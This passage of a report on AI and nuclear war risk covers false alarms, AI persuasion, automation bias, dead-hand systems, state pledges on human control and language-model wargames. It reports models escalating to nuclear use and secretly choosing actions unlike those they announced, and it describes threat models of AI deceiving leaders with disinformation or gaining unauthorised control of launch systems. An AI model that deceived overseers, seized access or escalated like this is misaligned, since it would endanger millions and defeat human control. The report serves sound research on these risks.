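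Historians still debate how close any of these alarms came to causing a launch. In each case, people found something that did not fit an attack, such as a missing signal from another sensor, an implausible number of missiles or a harmless flight path. AI would have been useful as an extra check, but dangerous if it had replaced the second sensor or the person who doubted the alarm.

### False information and persuasion

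A forged video of a foreign leader announcing an attack could lead a government to put its forces on alert or start a conventional attack. The video would be more dangerous before any alarm than during one, because it could not make satellites detect missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that third parties could also use AI for large-scale deception and propaganda during a crisis.

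An attacker could also target the AI that interprets the evidence. Geist and Lohn describe hacking the system, corrupting its training data, and feeding it misleading inputs once it is in use. A rival could also stage harmless-looking manoeuvres for years to set a false precedent. Much of this would help hide a real attack. A government might strike first because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that it had found a pattern of launches the enemy's AI would judge safe.

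To convince a leader of an attack that was not happening, someone would have to fool several kinds of sensor or the software that merges their data. Governments can also mislead themselves. In the early 1980s, a Soviet intelligence programme called VRYAN collected supposed signs that the United States was preparing for war and used a computer model to weigh them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that AI systems could repeat VRYAN's failings if they are given biased instructions about what data to collect, and so reinforce the fears behind those instructions.

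The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its first three experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

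| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In a fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, measured against the same kind of control. AI probably had the advantage because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on how many factual claims a persuader made than on how many were true, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

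These results are weak evidence about decisions made in the minutes after an alarm. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than the President might have to decide, and the participants read text from strangers about issues with little at stake for them. A president in an emergency conference listens to a few people he knows, who have access to sensor reports. To influence him, an outside AI would first have to gain access to that conference.

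Slow influence over months or years is more plausible. Leaders, their advisers and the analysts who brief them may all use AI to summarise what a rival is doing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But most leaders who use AI would use it repeatedly, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to a person's psychology makes them much more persuasive. The answer matters here because national leaders' personalities are unusually well documented, which would make it easier to tailor messages to them.

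A leader's existing suspicion of an attack can greatly affect how likely an attack seems once an alarm sounds. In the invented example, a leader who thought the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 would put it at 9% after the satellite alarm. If months of slanted briefings had raised the initial estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would raise it to 50%. Persuasion is therefore unlikely to cause a launch without an alarm, but it could make a false alarm much more dangerous.

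### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Kimball (2026) argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that leaders under stress are vulnerable to it, even though AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

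In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received right or wrong advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

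In the easier trials with AI advice, where participants could have checked the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These shares include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the figures were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure may be too high. The number of trials is close to what we would expect if they had counted all the AI advice in the easier rounds, including cases where the person's first answer was already right and they had no reason to switch.

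Distrusting an automated system can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew overruled the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

The experiment gives some reason to think training helps, but it does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets did the task in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were also better at it before they received any advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the source of the public sample, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it. Neither study tested presidents or generals, and participants faced no consequences for mistakes.

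The problem is harder in nuclear warning than in the experiment. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. They might therefore trust a warning system that had worked well for 20 years more than Petrov trusted his. Leaders would also have almost no data on how such a system performs in a real nuclear crisis, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out, so they could not know how much trust it deserved.

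Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop were less worried about AI output that people have time to check. An analyst with a week to study satellite images can look for other explanations, but a duty officer with three minutes may have only the program's conclusion.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Mobile missiles and submarines help a government wait to find out whether a warning of attack is real, because an enemy does not know where they are. If AI could find them, or if the government believed it could, waiting would seem much more dangerous.

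Geist and Lohn made an early version of this argument. They expected AI to help combine data from many sensors and recognise launchers in images, but they also showed why locating a mobile missile is not enough. It can drive away while the attacking weapon is in flight. If a launcher travels at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, and a warhead can destroy it within a radius r, the attacker needs at least this many warheads:

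n = (vt ÷ r)²

At a hypothetical launcher speed of 40 km/h, and with warheads that destroy launchers within 4 km, an attacker would need about three warheads per launcher for a ten-minute flight and about 25 for a 30-minute flight. In RAND's more detailed model, an attacker would also need three large warheads for a ten-minute flight. Better image analysis would not reduce these numbers. To do that, the attacker would have to base weapons very close to the launchers or keep updating the weapons' course in flight, and its opponent might notice the preparations.

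The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the launchers. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. On average, about five would survive, and those could destroy several cities.

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so hunters rely heavily on sound, and AI can only analyse signals that a sensor picks up. A day after its pursuers lose contact, a submarine moving at 9 km/h could be anywhere in an area of almost 150,000 square kilometres. Large numbers of cheap underwater drones could make lost contacts less common, but someone would have to build them, power them and get their data back to shore.

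States can also try to counter AI tracking of their nuclear forces. One group at a RAND workshop, which included a prominent expert on AI that learns to produce convincing fakes, thought states could use deceptive inputs to keep an enemy from tracking their launchers, because most machine-learning techniques are inherently vulnerable to such inputs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could keep forces hidden even from a superintelligent AI.

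The physical limits make a successful disarming strike unlikely for now, but leaders could still fear one. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. A leader who feared such a strike might launch on a warning he would otherwise have waited out.

American plans to stop missiles before launch add to this fear. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term "left of launch" to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy. The term now covers cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. Supporters see these as missile defence, and as possibly the only way to stop a small state's missiles from reaching a city. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that strikes on launchers amount to a first-strike capability,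 and that Russia and China will not accept that they are defensive, as the US describes them.

Such a strike depends on predicting a launch correctly. The New Republic reports that a system built by Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right. That 78% accuracy is little guide to how well the system would warn of a nuclear launch, because preparations for one are so rare that even a much more accurate system could produce mostly false alarms. Rhombus officials say their work once calmed a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which might have looked like nuclear escalation, was not.

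Kimball says India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear war. The risk would be higher if a country thought an attack was the start of an attempt to destroy its whole arsenal.

### Whether AI could give leaders more time

AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that AI in early warning systems could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024, Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles,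 or recognise a failing sensor.

Any filter that removes false alarms may also remove a real warning. How strict the filter should be depends on how much harm a missed warning could do. A country that relies on silo-based missiles would want to hear about every possible attack, while one with secure submarines could ignore doubtful signals and wait for proof. AI filters are therefore safest in countries that least need to launch on warning.

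AI could also shorten the assessment and leave more of the 30 minutes for thinking, but Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to leave people less time for judgement. Both could be right, because if software saves four minutes, commanders can give them to the President or plan for a faster response. The saved minutes may also be lost if an opponent's forces become faster too.

Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that decision takes political and military context that AI may lack. She warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and cites a strike that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab during the 2026 American-Israeli campaign against Iran. That strike was conventional, and bad intelligence can also mislead people when no AI is involved.

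Geist and Lohn's workshop participants expected the most dangerous period to come just after AI gains a new ability, when errors are common and users have not learned its limits. Later systems could make fewer mistakes than people. But a government that trusted its AI to predict a rival's response might take risks it had avoided when it was less certain.

Making retaliation less dependent on speed would be a more reliable way to gain time. A leader who knew that enough submarines would survive could wait hours for confirmation. AI could help a country find weaknesses in how it hides its forces before an enemy finds them. Geist and Lohn also suggest agreements to keep weapons that could destroy mobile missiles a certain distance from those missiles. Inspectors could count such weapons much more easily than inspect an algorithm.

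### The yearly chance of a nuclear war by mistake

The historical record offers one way to estimate the chance of a nuclear war starting by mistake. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no such war has happened in those 77 years. If the chance had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been 46%. At a constant 3.8% a year, it would have been 5%. The record therefore makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of 1%, 0.1% or almost zero. It also averages over decades with very different arsenals, warning systems and leaders.

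Another method multiplies the number of serious false alarms by the chance that one leads to a launch:

yearly chance = false alarms per year × chance of launch per alarm

The warnings of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 amount to five alarms in 77 years, or about 0.065 a year. If each alarm had a 1% chance of leading to a launch, the yearly chance of a launch would be about 0.065%. At 10% per alarm, it would be 0.65%. Five alarms without a launch are too few to tell which estimate is closer. Even if the chance were 45% per alarm, all five would pass without a launch about one time in twenty. Any secret alarms would raise the yearly rate of alarms, and the chance that an alarm leads to a launch would be much higher in a crisis than in a calm year.

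*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* argues that AI is very likely to change the risk of accidental nuclear war significantly, but could raise or lower it. The direction is hard to predict because AI could reduce one part of the risk while increasing another. If it halved the number of false alarms but made leaders three times as likely to act on each one, the yearly risk would rise by half.

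## Whether states will hand launch decisions to AI

A government could let software make some or all of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Fewer people, or none, would then have to believe a false alarm before a launch. There is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state has given AI this role. The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision, decades ago, with much simpler technology.

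### From maintenance to launch authority

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks, who sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight categories. The table shows each category and how risky it seemed. Most of the ratings follow a background paper by Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the US military's Joint Staff. The ratings for research and decision-making reflect the participants' views.

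| Use | What AI might do | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate explosions and ageing warheads | Lower |
| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor data and warn of launches | Modest |
| Decision-making | Advise the President and senior commanders | Extreme |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans, plot bomber routes | Fairly low |
| Communications | Route messages and find new paths after damage | Low |
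| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | Low |
| Force management | Organise logistics, training and deployments | Low |
| Force direction | Anything from keeping links open to launching by itself | Low to extreme |

Most of these uses are far from the launch decision, and some are already routine. American analysts use machine learning to sort satellite images, and the military chooses many of its targets, nuclear and conventional, from such images. Long thinks this use of machine learning may prevent errors like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

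The boundary between helping with a decision and making it is less clear. An American president can consult the Black Book, a binder that sets out the nuclear options. Long imagines a series of replacements for it. The first is a tablet with the same pages, and the next adds links to other databases. A later version works out what the President wants to know but has not asked, and the last recommends a course of action with its pros and cons. Long considers each step potentially reasonable but riskier than the one before. A government could take all of these steps without deciding to delegate anything. To prevent this, the Federation proposes that no support tool should move closer to the launch decision without new tests, a new review and fresh authorisation.

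Software could also take over part of an attack after the President has ordered it. If a missile failed at launch, AI could look for another that could reach the same target and work out which target the switch would leave uncovered. If the AI could redesign the attack by itself, it would decide some of what was hit. Long puts this at the risky end of the range, even with the President's authorisation.

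The US Defense Department's January 2026 strategy calls for faster adoption of AI throughout the military and describes this as a race. One speaker at the Federation's meeting argued that delay can be useful in a nuclear crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. Participants also wanted AI companies to rule out giving their systems launch authority. Governments may not accept such limits. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in a dispute over the company's safeguards in January 2026.

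### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Sensors that measured radiation, ground movement and air pressure looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
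3. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed the leaders were too, and gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

On this account, people made both the first and last decisions, but how much choice the official in the bunker had is less clear. Long writes that once the conditions were met, Perimeter would enable a launch "without further leadership action". That wording fits both an official who was free to refuse and one with standing orders to fire, who would be a much weaker safeguard. Because of secrecy, it is also unclear whether Russia still uses the system and how much it has changed it.

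Perimeter detected explosions, so it would not have reacted to a false alarm like the one in 1983, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight as missile launches. A single real explosion, for example from an accident or a terrorist bomb, would have been more dangerous. If it also cut the link to the leadership, it would have met both of the system's conditions.

Perimeter may have created one risk of a mistaken war, but it could also have reduced another by making a hasty launch less likely. A leader who trusts that his forces will retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on warning.

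Long attributes the system to Soviet politics. The United States also feared losing its leaders, so it gave commanders some authority and made clear who would succeed a dead president. The Soviet Union had no clear line of succession, and its civilian leaders and military did not trust each other. With a machine, Soviet leaders could guarantee retaliation without naming an heir or trusting a general in advance.

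Perimeter followed fixed rules that its designers could read and check. Schwartz and Horowitz warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a successor based on machine learning could be too complex for the people in charge to understand how it reached its decisions.

### What governments have promised

The table summarises the statements on human control that the Arms Control Association had collected by July 2026.

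| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases, both to inform the President's decisions and to carry them out |
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | August 2022, cited again in 2026 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
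| China | November 2024 and November 2025 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; human control of all relevant weapons systems |
| Russia | 2026 | A decisive role for human judgement, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| India | February 2026 | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Support for meaningful human control, which it urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse |
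| Israel, North Korea | None listed | – |

The United Kingdom and the United States joined France in its 2022 statement. China made its 2024 statement jointly with the United States, when Presidents Biden and Xi met that November.

In the defence act for 2025, the US Congress also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. The act has no comparable provision on the information that leads to those decisions. The administration's statement of May 2026 covers that information, but a later president could drop the statement without Congress's approval.

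The governments have not agreed on what any of this means. The American definition of a human "in the loop" dates from a 2012 policy and concerns weapons that select targets. Applied to a nuclear launch, it leaves several things open:

- whether the human must be the national leader or could be an officer in a bunker
- how much time that person must have
- whether they must see the evidence or only the software's conclusion
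- whether an order given in advance, before any attack, counts as a human decision.

A government that ran a system like Perimeter today could claim that humans controlled the decision, because a leader would switch the system on and an official would fire the missiles. Such a system would be harder to reconcile with the wording that Britain, France and the United States used in 2022, because software would supply the critical information that the leaders were dead.

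Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The objection has some merit, but keeping the terms out also lets Russia decide for itself what control requires.

In July 2026 the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association. That month its director, Daryl Kimball, spoke to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy about the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. In his remarks, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, he endorsed the view that governments can no longer deal with such problems in isolation.

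Any agreement would be as hard to verify as other limits on nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore emphasizes limits that states set for themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz still want a binding treaty, with matching laws in each country, because breaking a formal public promise would have worse consequences for a government than breaking an informal one.

### The case for automation

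Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known proposal for an American dead hand in War on the Rocks in 2019. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to an attack, and a surprise strike might destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

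The danger is real, but automation is only one answer to it. American submarines would probably survive such a strike, and they could still get orders from airborne command posts, commanders with delegated authority or sealed letters like Britain's. These methods have risks too, but they all have a person consider the situation before any weapon is launched.

A second argument for automation is that it could make nuclear threats more believable. If both sides can destroy each other, a threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins, because the other driver knows he can no longer swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine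 does something similar, because the consequences won't affect the machine's decision unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe three situations in which a government might be tempted to hand launch decisions to AI. It might fear that a stronger enemy would kill its leaders, or that AI-driven conventional warfare would defeat it before its leaders could respond. Or it might already be losing a conventional war and hope to stop its enemy with a nuclear threat.

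Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it. Similarly, a government would have to convince its rivals that its automated launch system existed and was switched on. It could hardly show them the code, which might reveal a weakness. But if rivals might believe a false claim, a government could get some of the benefit without building the system. Governments are therefore more likely to claim they have automated launch decisions than to actually do so.

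### The case against it

The main objection to handing launch decisions to AI is that the system might launch by mistake, since nobody could test it in a real nuclear war. An error would take effect faster than people could react. In 2010, automated trading helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the deaths from a mistaken launch would be irreversible.

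Hacking is another danger. An intruder might be able to trigger an automatic system with false sensor data, without having to forge an order that a crew would accept as genuine. A weakness could be destabilising even if nobody exploited it. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, some groups learned of a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of those groups chose to launch a nuclear attack.

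Automation also removes the leader's chance to change his mind. That makes the threat believable, but a misunderstanding about where the red line lies, or a pilot who crosses it by accident, could then start a nuclear war that neither government wants.

### An experiment on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read a vague Russian warning against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia and answered questions about it. They then read an explicit Russian threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom or other European countries. In one variant President Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO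 attack.

The researchers ran three studies:

| Study | Participants | Difference in design |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Text stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Left out that sentence |
| October 2024 | 117 members of parliament | As in the second study, but each participant read both variants |

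In the first study, explicit threats worked better than vague ones, whether a person or a machine controlled the launch. With explicit threats, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%.

People put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when a computer was in control than when Putin was, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when Putin was in control. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report a difference in belief of just over 13 percentage points among the public. Members of parliament were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated.

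The politicians did not, however, find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this made some of them more cautious. The difference could also be due to chance, since nine percentage points among 117 people is only 10 or 11 politicians.

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and turn against nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly increase these effects. The public, but not the politicians, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

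Automation would probably be less persuasive in a real crisis than it was in the experiment. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would have to wonder whether Russia was bluffing. They also answered a survey about an imaginary war, without advisers, allies or anything at stake. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

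Automation could make a threat somewhat more effective while making nuclear war much more likely. Suppose a rival crosses the red line with probability c, a launch then follows with probability f, and the system launches by mistake with probability e if nobody crosses the line:

chance of nuclear use = c × f + (1 − c) × e

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of crossing the line when a human leader makes the threat, and the leader has a 4% chance of carrying it out. The chance of nuclear use is then 2%, ignoring mistakes. Suppose a machine would launch 90% of the time if the rival crossed the line, and 1% of the time by mistake if the rival did not. If automation lowered the chance of a crossing from 50% to 41%, the chance of nuclear use would be about 37%. To keep it at 2%, automation would have to lower the chance of a crossing to about 1%.

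A real government might well react more strongly than survey participants did if it were sure that a machine would launch. But the example shows why a leader who cares only about winning the confrontation could find automation attractive even when it is terrible for everyone, including his own country.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

Nobody has published a test of an AI system built to control nuclear launches, but several researchers have put general-purpose language models in charge of imaginary countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues did this in 2024 with models that are now well out of date. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* summarises their results: most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

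In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

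At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The table shows Payne's percentages as counts. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
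| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games because of a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign intended only for military targets.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario set a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six sides it played and never won. With one, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline may not be restrained in a crisis where a government has half an hour to decide.

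None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces, but the score did not count dead civilians. So nuclear weapons were often a good way to win, and 21 games are too few to estimate how often the models would use them under other rules.

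*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by contrast, tests models on many single decisions. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn these into 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack.

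Every model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The combined share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers were also unstable. All five agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, even though only the order of the options changed.

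The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the wording of the prompt did. Models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the rate for three models, by at most about eight percentage points.

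The multiple-choice format may exaggerate how readily models choose force. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models picked it 19% of the time, often to suggest a mix of options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The study also has no human answers, so it cannot show whether the models are more or less aggressive than officials would be.

### What such games can show

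GPT-5.2 played 14 sides in Payne's games and used nuclear weapons as 9 of them, but it recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark. One reason for the gap is that a game offers many chances to escalate, with Payne's lasting about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way each side reacted to the other.

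The rate of nuclear use therefore depends on the test as much as on the model. A military system would have its own instructions, data and safeguards, so it might behave differently from the models tested. Developers have released much more capable models since then, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

These studies provide almost no evidence on whether a government would put AI in charge of its missiles. That is a political choice, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The studies are more relevant to AI as an adviser. A president who asked a model the same question twice might be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time and a conventional one the second. If he asked only once, he would not know that the advice could vary. Nuclear threats might also come to seem more normal if military planners used such a model to draw up options.

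The results could make delegation less likely if leaders pay attention to them, because it is hard to justify giving a launch decision to software whose answer changes with the order of the options.

### Whether leaders would give up the power

The strongest reason to doubt that states will automate launch decisions is that the leaders who would have to approve it would lose power. Schwartz and Horowitz note that political leaders rarely like to give up personal control over important decisions, and expect most leaders to reject automation because of its dangers. A leader who automated a threat could not call it off as a concession or make an exception for a mistake, and his own life would depend on the software.

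The Soviet leadership built Perimeter despite all this, but it gave up very little control, because the system would act only if the leaders were out of contact and probably dead. This suggests that leaders could accept a system that leaves them in full control while they are alive and lets a machine take over afterwards. Long speculates that a ruler who refused to name a successor might want an AI imitation of his own judgement to make the launch decision for him, though nobody knows how faithful such an imitation could be.

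A government is most likely to want to hand launch decisions to AI if its leader trusts neither his generals nor a potential successor, and its nuclear forces might not survive a first strike. North Korea fits this better than the other eight nuclear-armed states. Kim Jong Un has sole command of its nuclear forces by law, it has no operational submarine-launched missiles, and the Arms Control Association lists no promise from it to keep humans in control. There is no public evidence that North Korea is building such a system.

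States with secure submarines and a clear line of succession have much less to gain from handing launch decisions to AI. A more plausible path for them is the gradual one Long describes, in which the President keeps launch authority but relies more and more on software for information about what is happening and what he can do. This would not break any promises governments have made, as long as a person gave the final order. How much that person's judgement still counted would depend on whether they could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Participants at the Federation's meeting wanted testers to study this by evaluating officers and software together under realistic conditions, instead of testing the model alone.

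## Assessments of the whole path, and their critics

Most research on AI and nuclear weapons covers one part of the path, such as early warning or fissile material. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, May 2025) is one of the few attempts to assess the whole path, though it considers extinction rather than mass casualties.

### The hypothesis RAND tried to refute

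The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a counterexample. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

For nuclear weapons, RAND's team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team could not rule out extinction by disease, and it considered the mass production of very strong greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, though what AI would add was unclear.

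The team considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear use:

- A government deliberately brings AI into its launch decisions.
- AI deceives the people who make those decisions. It could use "soft" disinformation, such as messages about a rival's intentions that make a strike seem necessary, or "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated sensor data.
- AI gains unauthorised control of launch systems, most likely through computer networks.

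These match the delegation, misleading and break-in routes. All three involve existing weapons, so the verdict does not cover AI that helps someone build new weapons.

The verdict depends mainly on what the weapons could do rather than on how hard they are to launch. In Scientific American, Vermeer argues that people are too numerous and too spread out for explosions to reach them all, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. He also says that even attacks on the places with the most material to burn would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The farmland argument fits the fallout estimates. The dinosaur comparison is weaker, because nobody knows how little ash would be enough to kill all humans.

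The team also concluded that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear use, because command systems have strict safeguards, the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports. The team said this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or got into the systems without permission. But such safeguards do not prevent a president from being misled. The conclusion also predates the AI break-ins of 2026.

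AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds a reason to doubt that governments would delegate the decision to AI: developers have no data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

The wording of the hypothesis favours the sceptical side, because only a conclusive threat would refute it. It could remain unrefuted even if extinction were fairly likely, so the physical argument about warheads and survivors is better evidence than the team's failure to find a scenario.

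### Why ten million deaths would take less

A RAND team that included Lathrop and Moon defines global catastrophic risks as those that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and existential risks as those that could cause extinction (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024).

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. Most are unnecessary for a nuclear war that kills ten million people.

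| Capability | Why extinction would require it | Whether ten million deaths would |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | The attack would take deliberate effort against major obstacles | No, because leaders could start a war over a false alarm |
| Control of key physical systems | The AI would have to launch weapons or run factories | Only if it hijacked a launch or a state delegated one |
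| Ability to persuade people and avoid detection | People could otherwise stop it during a long campaign | Not always, because faulty software can mislead people by accident |
| Ability to operate without human maintainers | It would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed | No, because the explosions alone could kill that many |

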